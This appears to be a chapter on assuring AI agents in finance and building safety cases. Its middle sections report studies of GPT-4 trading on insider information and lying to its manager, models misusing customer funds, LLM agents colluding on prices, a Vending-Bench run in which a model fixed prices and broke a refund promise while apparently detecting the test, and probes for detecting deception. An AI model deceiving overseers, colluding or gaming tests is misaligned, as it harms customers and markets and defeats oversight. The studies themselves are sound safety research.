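A supervisor has little chance of checking a trading agent's plans one by one, because the agent can place thousands of orders in the time it takes to read one. This speed is one reason finance needs different evidence from driving. In addition, opponents search for an agent's weaknesses, the agent's own trades change the prices it faces, and many firms may run agents built on the same model.

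### Opponents and moving prices

A fraudster who finds a weakness in a payments agent will exploit it repeatedly, whereas floods don't become more common because self-driving taxis handle them badly. Repeated exploitation can raise the payments agent's failure rate from its ordinary average to as much as $\max_i\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is its failure rate on requests of type i.

Suppose the invoice agent misreads one unusual layout half the time, and one ordinary invoice in 10,000 has that layout. This adds only one error per 20,000 payments, well inside the permitted one in 4,000. But a fraudster who sends only invoices with that layout succeeds half the time. Testers can look for the worst case by attacking the agent themselves, but if they find nothing, a more inventive fraudster may still find a weakness they missed.

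Trading agents have a further problem. Developers usually test a strategy by replaying past prices, which cannot react to the agent's orders as a live market would. A common rule of thumb for the price change that an order causes is

$$\text{price change}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the order and V is the day's trading volume. For a share with 2 per cent volatility, an order for a thousandth of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.06 per cent, and an order ten times larger moves it by about 0.2 per cent. A strategy that gains 0.1 per cent per trade in the replay would probably make money at the smaller size and lose it at the larger one. A successful pilot with small sums is therefore weak evidence about the same agent with large ones.

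### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program that caused the loss contained no machine learning, and Knight's engineers could read every line of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server, so the switch started Power Peg there instead. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares, so Power Peg kept sending orders. While handling 212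 customer orders, it made more than four million trades and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, which are bets on falling prices.

Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither stopped the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an enforced limit would have taken effect almost at once. While trading continued, staff tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

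An automatic stop would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. This is the best argument for putting an agent's limits outside the model, and it applies whether or not engineers understand the trading program. After a stop, the firm still holds whatever it has already bought, so the limit has to be small enough for the firm to survive selling those positions at a bad price.

### How a bank validates a model

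Banks validate models before they rely on them. In the US, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed.

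A reviewer checks conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. For a conventional credit score, the reviewer can ask why each variable is included and whether higher debt should lower the score. The regulators accept that theory may not help with some models and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. A language-model agent that assesses loans contains no written theory of who repays. The reviewer can read its instructions and list of tools, but tracing its computation would only partly explain how it judges an applicant.

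In lending, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. If an agent gives "income too low" as its reason when something else in the file determined its answer, the bank may unknowingly pass on a false reason to the applicant. A bank can avoid this by having the agent collect and summarise the documents and basing the decision on a conventional score, although an inaccurate summary could still distort the score.

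Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. This suits a model that estimates the chance of default, but an agent's output is often an action, such as an email or a change to a case file, and no later event shows whether it was right. Even when there is such an event, it may come late. A lender needs only about 1,400 loans to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 2 to 3 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. But it may have to wait a year or more for those defaults to occur, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

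Past data can't easily fill the gap, because a language model's training data may describe the events it is supposed to predict. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could recall exact values of economic series from before the end of their training data. Telling the models to ignore later events did not solve the problem. A test on last year's market may therefore measure memory rather than judgement. Only data from after the end of the model's training is safe to use, and for a new model there may be only a few months of it.

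Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. An agent itself may also change when the supplier updates the model or somebody edits a prompt or adds a tool. A bank that monitors only average accuracy could miss a rare mistaken payment large enough to outweigh all the correct ones.

Effective challenge is difficult when a bank buys its model. The regulators acknowledge that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design and performance. Even if the supplier of a large language model disclosed everything, the bank's experts would be unable to explain the model's decisions. They can still challenge the parts of the system that the bank controls, which are the agent's permissions, its spending limits and the tests behind the claims made for it.

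### What American regulators changed in 2026

SR 26-2, issued on 17 April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they want a bank's effort in managing a model to depend on how much it relies on the model and for what purpose. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if it tells those affected about the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use. The regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of a model.

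SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote adds that banks should still use their ordinary risk management to determine what governance and controls such systems need. A bank may therefore have a detailed framework for the credit score that an agent consults but none designed for the agent itself. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that this has given banks more flexibility but left "a vacuum in terms of supervisory expectations". Mike Hsu formerly ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks and one of the three agencies behind the guidance. The criticism is fair, though extending SR 26-2 to agents would have given banks advice that they could decline to follow.

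In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, the agencies also said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this joint request as planned, and it seems not to have appeared by the end of November 2026. The third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), has separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The FDIC's request mentions agentic AI.

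In June, examiners were already asking banks about "kill switches" and human oversight, CNA reported, citing unnamed sources. By October, they were asking how banks limit, monitor, audit and shut down agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of generative AI and AI agents (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk tiers, which depend on consequences and autonomy rather than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than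 an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier changes it.

The OCC's framework only partly closes the gap for national banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC set no new requirements for banks and told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. It gives examiners a list of sensible questions, but no failure rate or number of tests for judging the answers.

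### A simulated trader that hid its reasons

Some evidence on how language models behave in financial jobs comes from experiments that put them under pressure. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional firm. The firm was doing badly, the model's manager wanted better results, and the model had searched for good trades without success. A colleague then tipped it off about an unannounced merger. The manager had told the model that the firm disapproved of insider trading.

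GPT-4 traded on an insider tip about a merger in roughly three-quarters of runs. When it did, it nearly always gave its manager another reason for the trade, and it usually denied having known about the merger when the manager asked. It often acknowledged the tip in its private written reasoning. The behaviour was less common when the researchers reduced the pressure or explicitly prohibited insider trading in the instructions.

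GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers designed the scenario to bring out bad behaviour, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show how often a current agent would break the law. Later work has still found similar conduct in other models. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues had a range of models play the head of a financial firm who could secretly use customers' money to cover its debts. How often they misused the money varied greatly between models and changed with the expected profit and the regulatory environment.

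Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeated the insider-trading scenario with Llama 3.3, an open model, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on simpler examples of honesty and deception, then applied it to the model's activations in this and other scenarios. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. They still judged such probes inadequate as a robust defence. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a bank handling a million harmless exchanges a month would get 10,000 false alarms.

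A bank can prevent much of the harm without detecting deception. Firms already keep restricted lists of companies about which they hold inside information, and software can block any order in those shares, whatever the agent's motive. This works only if somebody has put the company on the list, so it would miss a tip that reached the agent by email before compliance staff knew about it.

### Collusion without an agreement

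Agents can also cause harm that no test of a single agent would reveal. Economists have studied this with learning algorithms that set prices by trial and error. They measure the result on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where π is the algorithms' average profit, $\pi_N$ is the profit under competition and $\pi_M$ is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. If competition yields 100 and monopoly 140, algorithms that earn 134 score 0.85. Calvano and colleagues obtained about that score in their main experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate. Each learned to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of its own.

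Dou, Goldstein and Ji extended this work to share trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They took a standard market model in which some traders know more than others about a share's value, and replaced the informed traders with learning algorithms. The algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, and did so in two different ways.

When there was little random trading by others, the algorithms limited their orders so that prices revealed less of the information they held. If the price moved as though a rival had traded more aggressively, they retaliated by trading more aggressively for a while. When random trading was heavy, prices were too noisy to reveal a rival's behaviour, but the algorithms still traded cautiously. A few unlucky losses had led them to abandon aggressive strategies before they could learn that these were usually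 profitable. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected less information and other investors found it harder to trade.

A reviewer who tested one of these algorithms alone would see cautious, profitable trading, and a search for messages between the firms would find nothing. The evidence is limited because such algorithms need very long training in an unchanging market. Calvano's took an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle, while real markets change constantly and have many more participants.

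Language models remove part of that objection because they have already learned what prices are for. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices against each other. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high those prices were. A bank that checks an agent's prompt for accuracy would have no reason to notice wording that has this effect.

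### Tests with money at stake

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, the best result so far. In a version with competing machines, the model openly colluded, persuading its rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it showed signs of having detected the simulation, so the test is weak evidence of how often it would do this for a real shop. The test does show that a high score on a business task can include profits from conduct that would be illegal.

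Tests of financial research measure something closer to ordinary accuracy. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), from the testing company Vals AI, has 537 questions that analysts might answer from company filings. The best model in the first round of tests got 46.8 per cent right, and Anthropic reported about 61 per cent for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models have probably done better. An analyst who checks the sources can make good use of a tool that is often wrong, but an agent that traded on its own answers with the same error rate would make ruinous losses.

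Results from live trading are harder to interpret. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost between roughly 30 and 60 per cent. All six traded over the same period, so the ranking might have reversed in a different one. The losses are better evidence because they show how much risk the models took without tighter external limits.

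### Herding and the Bank of England

When many firms use similar agents, those agents may buy or sell together. Suppose 100 traders each place an order whose size varies around zero with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two orders is ρ. The standard deviation of their combined order is

$$s\sqrt{100\,(1+99\rho)}$$

If 100 AI agents trade the same asset and each agent's net order has a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of their combined order depends on how correlated their orders are. It is 10s if the agents act independently, because most purchases and sales cancel out. It rises to 33s if the correlation between each pair of orders is 0.1, and to 71s if it is 0.5. Each agent could behave exactly as its owner intended and still contribute to a price swing that none of them would have caused alone.

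Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June 2026 that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design encourage herding. It may also use the simulations to explore whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals.

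Experimental evidence on herding is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve gave language models a trading game that economists had previously run with people. The models relied more on their own information than people had and followed the crowd less. But they could be induced to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice. Each trader in the game had separate private information, whereas agents at different banks may read the same news at the same time and interpret it with the same model.

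Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that markets might need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. American share markets already have circuit breakers. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 index pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day.

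Past trading halts only partly support the idea. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in one futures market was enough to stabilise prices there, but many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. A likely reason is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them. Agents that had learned the threshold could do this faster. Knight's purchases and short sales were nearly equal, so a circuit breaker tied to an index would not have stopped it. Firms therefore need their own limits as well.

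In April, Breeden told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole, but that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that advances in AI had already increased risks to financial stability, but from cyberattacks and operational disruption rather than from trading agents.

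### Drafting, paying and trading

The April finding makes sense given what most financial agents do. Trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden. Hsu and colleagues report that about 1,500 employees at the Singaporean bank DBS use agents to draft credit assessments, and that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, all reviewed by people first. In all these cases, someone can discard a mistake before it has any effect, whereas an autonomous trading agent has already bought or sold by the time anyone sees its mistake.

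A model's success at drafting is therefore poor evidence that it should be allowed to trade. Drafting also carries some of the market risk. If analysts at fifty funds ask the same model about a company and get the same wrong answer, they may all sell the company's shares, even if each of them approves the decision carefully.

Shoppers have mostly used agents to recommend purchases and made the payments themselves, but companies are now working to automate payment too. Breeden asks how a customer can securely consent to many future transactions, and who pays when an agent gets one wrong. A customer's spending cap would limit the size of the loss. Herding is a problem for savings too. Senator Ruben Gallego warned at a hearing that agents checking for risk could set off a bank run, FedScoop reported. Each agent would serve its customer well by moving savings out of a doubtful bank, but a million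 agents doing so at once would destroy the bank.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

In a working draft of September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in which a bank claims that one deployed agent functions reliably within a stated boundary. This claim is meant to replace the vague question of whether an agent is reliable. The boundary has four parts, shown here for their example of an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering.

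| Part of the boundary | What the bank states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, from T0 to T4 | T2: a person approves every material action |
| Operational design domain | The task, data, customers and jurisdiction | Alerts on retail customers, for two patterns of laundering |
| Action classes | What the agent may and may not do | May read, analyse, draft and recommend; may not close cases, file reports or contact customers |
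| Control envelope | The safeguards around it | Analyst approval, read-only access to data, a full record |

Each entry suggests a test that the agent could fail. If the agent's credentials let it write to a database listed as read-only in the Profile, that entry is false. If the approval records show analysts accepting everything by reflex, the agent belongs in tier T3, where it works alone and asks for help only when it needs it. The Profile also has floors, which are minimum conditions the agent must meet however good its average score is. For example, the alert agent must not invent facts in a report. This sample Profile is valid for one month, or until the model, tools, controls or types of alert change materially.

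The evidence has three levels of strength. At Level 1 the bank compiles its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does the testing. A Profile's overall level is that of its weakest part, so a bank can't use independent tests of the agent's permissions to hide an untested claim about human approval. This rule is sensible and would make a buyer's or examiner's work much easier.

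A Profile alone doesn't establish a failure rate. Suppose the alert agent completes 300 test cases without attempting a prohibited action. By the zero-failure bound, it might still attempt one in up to about 1 per cent of cases. If it handles 10,000 alerts a month, that is up to about 100 attempts. The controls should block most of these before they do harm, so the safety claim depends mainly on how reliably the controls work. The draft leaves open how many times a bank should repeat a test and how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them.

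A Profile also does not cover the agent's explanations or its fairness, which Hsu and colleagues leave to other frameworks, so a lender would need separate evidence on both. Because each Profile describes a single deployment, two banks could have flawless Profiles even if their agents sell the same shares at the same moment. Profiles do record which model each agent uses, so a regulator that collected them could at least count how many banks depend on the same one.

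The draft contains no results from real deployments. Hsu and colleagues plan to start with a shared vocabulary and self-reported Profiles, then have banks test their own agents. They would consider that stage a success if the findings surprised the banks, for instance by revealing a control that, like Knight's $2 million limit, existed in the documents but not in the running system.

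## Building a safety case and rating confidence in it

An examiner who reads an Agent Reliability Profile can see what a bank has checked, but still has to work out whether those checks together show that the agent is safe enough to use. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and defence set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The writer has to argue about outcomes, not just list the tests run or standards followed. Readers should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

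### A small case for a delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to deliver groceries with small pavement robots. Each robot has a trained network that judges from camera images whether a road is clear to cross. It also has a laser scanner connected to a short stopping rule that engineers wrote. The company's top claim is that the robot, running one named software version, is acceptably safe to deliver groceries without an escort on the mapped pavements of one district, in daylight, throughout the year, at up to 6 km/h. "Acceptably safe" here means no more than one injury needing hospital treatment per million deliveries.

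The engineers identify four hazards. The robot could hit somebody, roll into traffic, stall where it forces a wheelchair user into the road, or catch fire. The top claim follows if the list is complete, the company controls each hazard, and the remaining risks add up to less than the target. They break these conditions into narrower claims until every branch of the argument ends in evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Depends on the network's internals? |
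|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list leaves out nothing serious | Hazard workshops, incident reports from similar robots | An unlisted hazard, such as a dog's lead catching on a wheel | No |
| The robot stops before it hits a person | Braking tests, inspection of the stopping rule | The scanner misses a child lying down | No |
| It stays off the road except at approved crossings | Positioning tests, a check of the map | Satellite positions drift beside tall buildings | No |
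| It crosses only when the road is clear | 30,000 recorded crossings without a wrong decision | The recordings include few electric scooters | No, for crossings like those recorded |
| Its crossing decisions stay reliable on unfamiliar streets | Experiments that edit the network's activations | Parts of the network that nobody examined also affect the decision | Yes |
| Staff remove a stalled robot within ten minutes | Timed drills | Many robots stall at once | No |
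| The battery does not catch fire | Standard battery tests | Repeated bumps on kerbs damage the cells | No |

The 30,000 crossings support a rate of wrong decisions below one in 10,000 by the zero-failure bound, and the company can reach that figure without understanding the network. Understanding it becomes important when the company makes claims about streets where it has not tested. For example, the network might have learned to cross when other pedestrians do, in which case it would do well on busy streets and fail on an empty one. Editing activations could expose this, although the maze experiments showed that researchers can find part of a mechanism and miss the rest.

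The company could drop this sub-claim by running the robot only on streets like those in the recordings. It would then have to show that the two sets of streets are alike in the ways that affect the network's decisions, which may require some knowledge of what the network responds to.

Sub-claims can also conflict. Stopping for an obstacle protects a pedestrian, but a robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of traffic. Engineers who checked stopping and crossing separately could find both sub-claims true and still have an unsafe robot. They need a further claim about obstacles that appear during a crossing.

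### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) introduced one of the most developed methods for building and judging these arguments. Each step should be as close to deductive as possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires a side-claim stating the condition under which the step holds. For example, to conclude that the robot is safe because its four hazards are controlled, the argument needs the side-claim that there are no other hazards.

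Engineers first record what they measured, such as 200 stops without contact, then argue for what it means, such as that the robot stops before it hits a person. To judge how much evidence E supports a claim C, they can compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\neg C)}$$

A robot whose brakes fail in the wet would pass a dry test almost as often as a good robot, so the ratio of the good robot's pass rate to the faulty one's is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. If nearly all good robots passed a wet test but only one in ten faulty robots did, the ratio would be about 10, and passing would be much better evidence.

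Assurance 2.0 uses the term defeater for a reason to doubt part of the argument. A video of the robot bumping into a child is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. A faulty clock in the test equipment is an undermining defeater, because it casts doubt on the evidence. Testing the brakes only on level ground creates an undercutting defeater, because the results may be accurate but don't show that the robot can stop on a hill.

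An unresolved doubt about a claim, called a defeater, leaves that claim and every claim that depends on it unsupported. The engineers have to refute the doubt, change the robot or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They aim for a case that people have challenged so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) bases justified confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. The robot's engineers can understand the stopping rule that well, but not the network. On this view, they should make as little as possible depend on the network.

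### Confidence in the claim and risk inside it

Bloomfield and Rushby put a number on confidence only after an argument has passed these checks. This number is separate from any probability stated in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a weather forecaster's confidence. A forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times out of 20 can be 95 per cent confident in the prediction. For the robot, the rate of one injury per million deliveries is part of the claim, and the assessor might be 95 per cent confident that the claim is true.

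The remaining 5 per cent can contribute most of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the robot would injure someone once in 10,000 deliveries if the argument were wrong. The expected injury rate is then

$$0.95\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}+0.05\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx\frac{6}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

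The expected injury rate is six times the target. Even if the company cut the robot's claimed injury rate to a tenth, the expected rate would still be about five times the target, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### Why multiplying can mislead

To rate the top claim, an assessor has to combine confidence in the sub-claims. The obvious method, multiplying the probabilities, assumes that the sub-claims are independent.

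Suppose the company tested stopping, positioning and crossing in a single summer. All three sub-claims then depend on the assumption that summer tests represent the whole year, and the assessor gives that a probability of 90 per cent. If the assumption is right, each sub-claim has a 99 per cent probability of being true, independently of the others. If low winter sun and wet leaves make it wrong, each has only a 50 per cent probability. Confidence in any one sub-claim is therefore

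$$0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.5=0.941$$

The top claim needs all three to be true. Multiplying 0.941 by itself three times gives about 83 per cent, but the correct figure is

$$0.9\times0.99^3+0.1\times0.5^3\approx0.886$$

Multiplying gives too low a figure here because it counts the doubt about winter three times. An assessor who knew nothing about how the sub-claims were related could say only that the correct figure lies between 82 and 94 per cent.

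When two pieces of evidence support the same sub-claim, a shared assumption makes multiplication too optimistic. Suppose street trials and a simulation both suggest that the robot crosses safely, and each has a 5.9 per cent chance of being misleading, made up in the same way as before. Multiplying these chances suggests that both will mislead only 0.35 per cent of the time. But if the engineers built the simulation from the summer recordings, the correct probability is

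$$0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.5^2\approx0.025$$

This is about seven times higher. In either example, the assessor should state the assumption about winter as a separate claim. Doing so would make it clear that winter tests would raise confidence more than further summer tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby originally recommended multiplying the confidence ratings of the sub-claims or, more cautiously, adding up the doubts. In their 2025 report, they no longer recommend either method for general use and instead choose a calculation according to how the sub-claims are related. The table below uses their example of three sub-claims rated at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

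| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, relationship unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| All necessary, each depending on the one before | Multiply the conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Equally important, separate parts of a problem | Take the average | 0.85 |
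| Evidence for the same claim that completely overlaps | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The result depends much more on how the sub-claims relate to each other than on small changes in their ratings. An assessor who wrongly treats overlapping evidence as independent would reduce the apparent doubt from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

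In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers write both a program and its tests from one specification. If the specification is wrong, the program may do the wrong thing and the tests may accept it. Under the example's illustrative figures, an incorrect system passes the tests 33 per cent of the time. Checking first that the specification is suitable for testing reduces this to 13 per cent.

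### Barrett's trial on a frontier-AI argument

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, by expanding part of an existing sketch of a safety case for cyber misuse. One claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model. One defeater was that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

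This small fragment had three sub-claims resting on evidence and four side-claims, and each of these seven parts needed a rating. Multiplying invented ratings of between 60 and 90 per cent gave 17 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding the doubts (each rating's shortfall from 100 per cent) gave a total above 100 per cent, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero. For 95 per cent confidence in this fragment, each part would need a rating of about 99.3 per cent, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

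Barrett and colleagues suspected that assuming independence was part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that multiplication is correct for these three sub-claims because each depends on the success of the previous one. Their figure was about 22 per cent because they left out the final side-claim. The low result therefore comes from the ratings, which were invented, so it is not evidence of how quickly a real developer could respond.

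The older calculations also penalise an engineer for splitting one vague claim into three precise ones. Each new claim carries a little doubt, so the product of the confidence values falls even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested adjusting the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues noted that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

Language models played a panel of experts to make the ratings more reproducible. They estimated a probability, compared their reasons and revised their estimates. Other assessors could at least repeat this process. But models trained on similar text may make the same errors, so their agreement could be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

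Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical ratings are hard to justify, though producing them can improve a safety case. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Some of that scepticism is well founded. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examined twelve methods for NASA. Proponents had mostly supported each method with a single example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples that gave implausible results, altering the original ones where possible, and found them for nine of the twelve methods.

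Some methods of combining confidence in sub-claims let strong ones hide a weak one. If confidence that a hazard is controlled is 95 per cent for 19 of a robot's hazards and 5 per cent for the twentieth, the average is 90.5 per cent. The figure can also depend on how the writer divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but if the writer splits the stronger one into ten, each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent.

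Another method's confidence rating barely changed when its most important assumption failed. Its example was an argument that a system was safe because engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would reject the arguments in these examples as unsound before calculating anything. They also multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim, so near-certainty that the hazard list is incomplete would reduce the result almost to zero. For the divided claim, they say an honest assessor would give each smaller piece of evidence a lower rating. These are reasonable answers to the extreme examples. An average could still hide a sub-claim that reviewers had accepted at 70 per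 cent, although anyone who looked at the individual ratings would see it.

Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies to show that a method gives trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with reasoning and worked examples, which do not meet that request. They recommend using numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help. For the robot, such a comparison could show that winter tests would be more useful than another summer of recordings, but it could not show that a 95 per cent confidence figure is accurate.

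### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. The UN Regulation is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types, while the Global Technical Regulation is for countries, such as the United States, that adopt such rules through their own law. China said at an earlier meeting that its national rules would build on the technical regulation with more detailed provisions.

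GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation. Manufacturers must "implement a Safety Management System" and "conduct multi-pillar validation", which means virtual, track and real-world testing. They must also "document a comprehensive safety case" showing that the vehicle can perform the entire driving task safely. After deployment, they must monitor and report on its performance.

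According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, auditors must examine the safety management system, which must cover the vehicle's full life cycle. Test environments must meet "strict credibility criteria", because a clean simulation record is not evidence of safety on real roads if the simulation omits what makes them difficult. Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses "no unreasonable risk", and it must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data for oversight.

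Monitoring in service can reveal that a software update has invalidated part of a safety case, as Waymo's August 2025 update invalidated the part about school buses. Neither summary of the UN rules mentions requiring a level of confidence or an explanation of the vehicle's internal decisions, so a manufacturer may be able to meet the rules with evidence about its processes, tests and driving record.

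### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators ask more about the learned component itself, because engineers can't trace a network's individual weights back to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" to address this, and published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under learning assurance, engineers define the operating domain, show that the data cover it, control the training process and check that performance carries over to data the network has not seen.

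EASA also wants explanations suited to the people who develop, use or investigate the system. It accepts that engineers may not be able to open the "black box" far enough, in which case they need extra safeguards to deal with the remaining uncertainty.

In November 2025, EASA issued Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 and took comments until February 2026. The notice covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA has left more autonomous systems for later. The proposal is a step towards rules and does not itself bind manufacturers.

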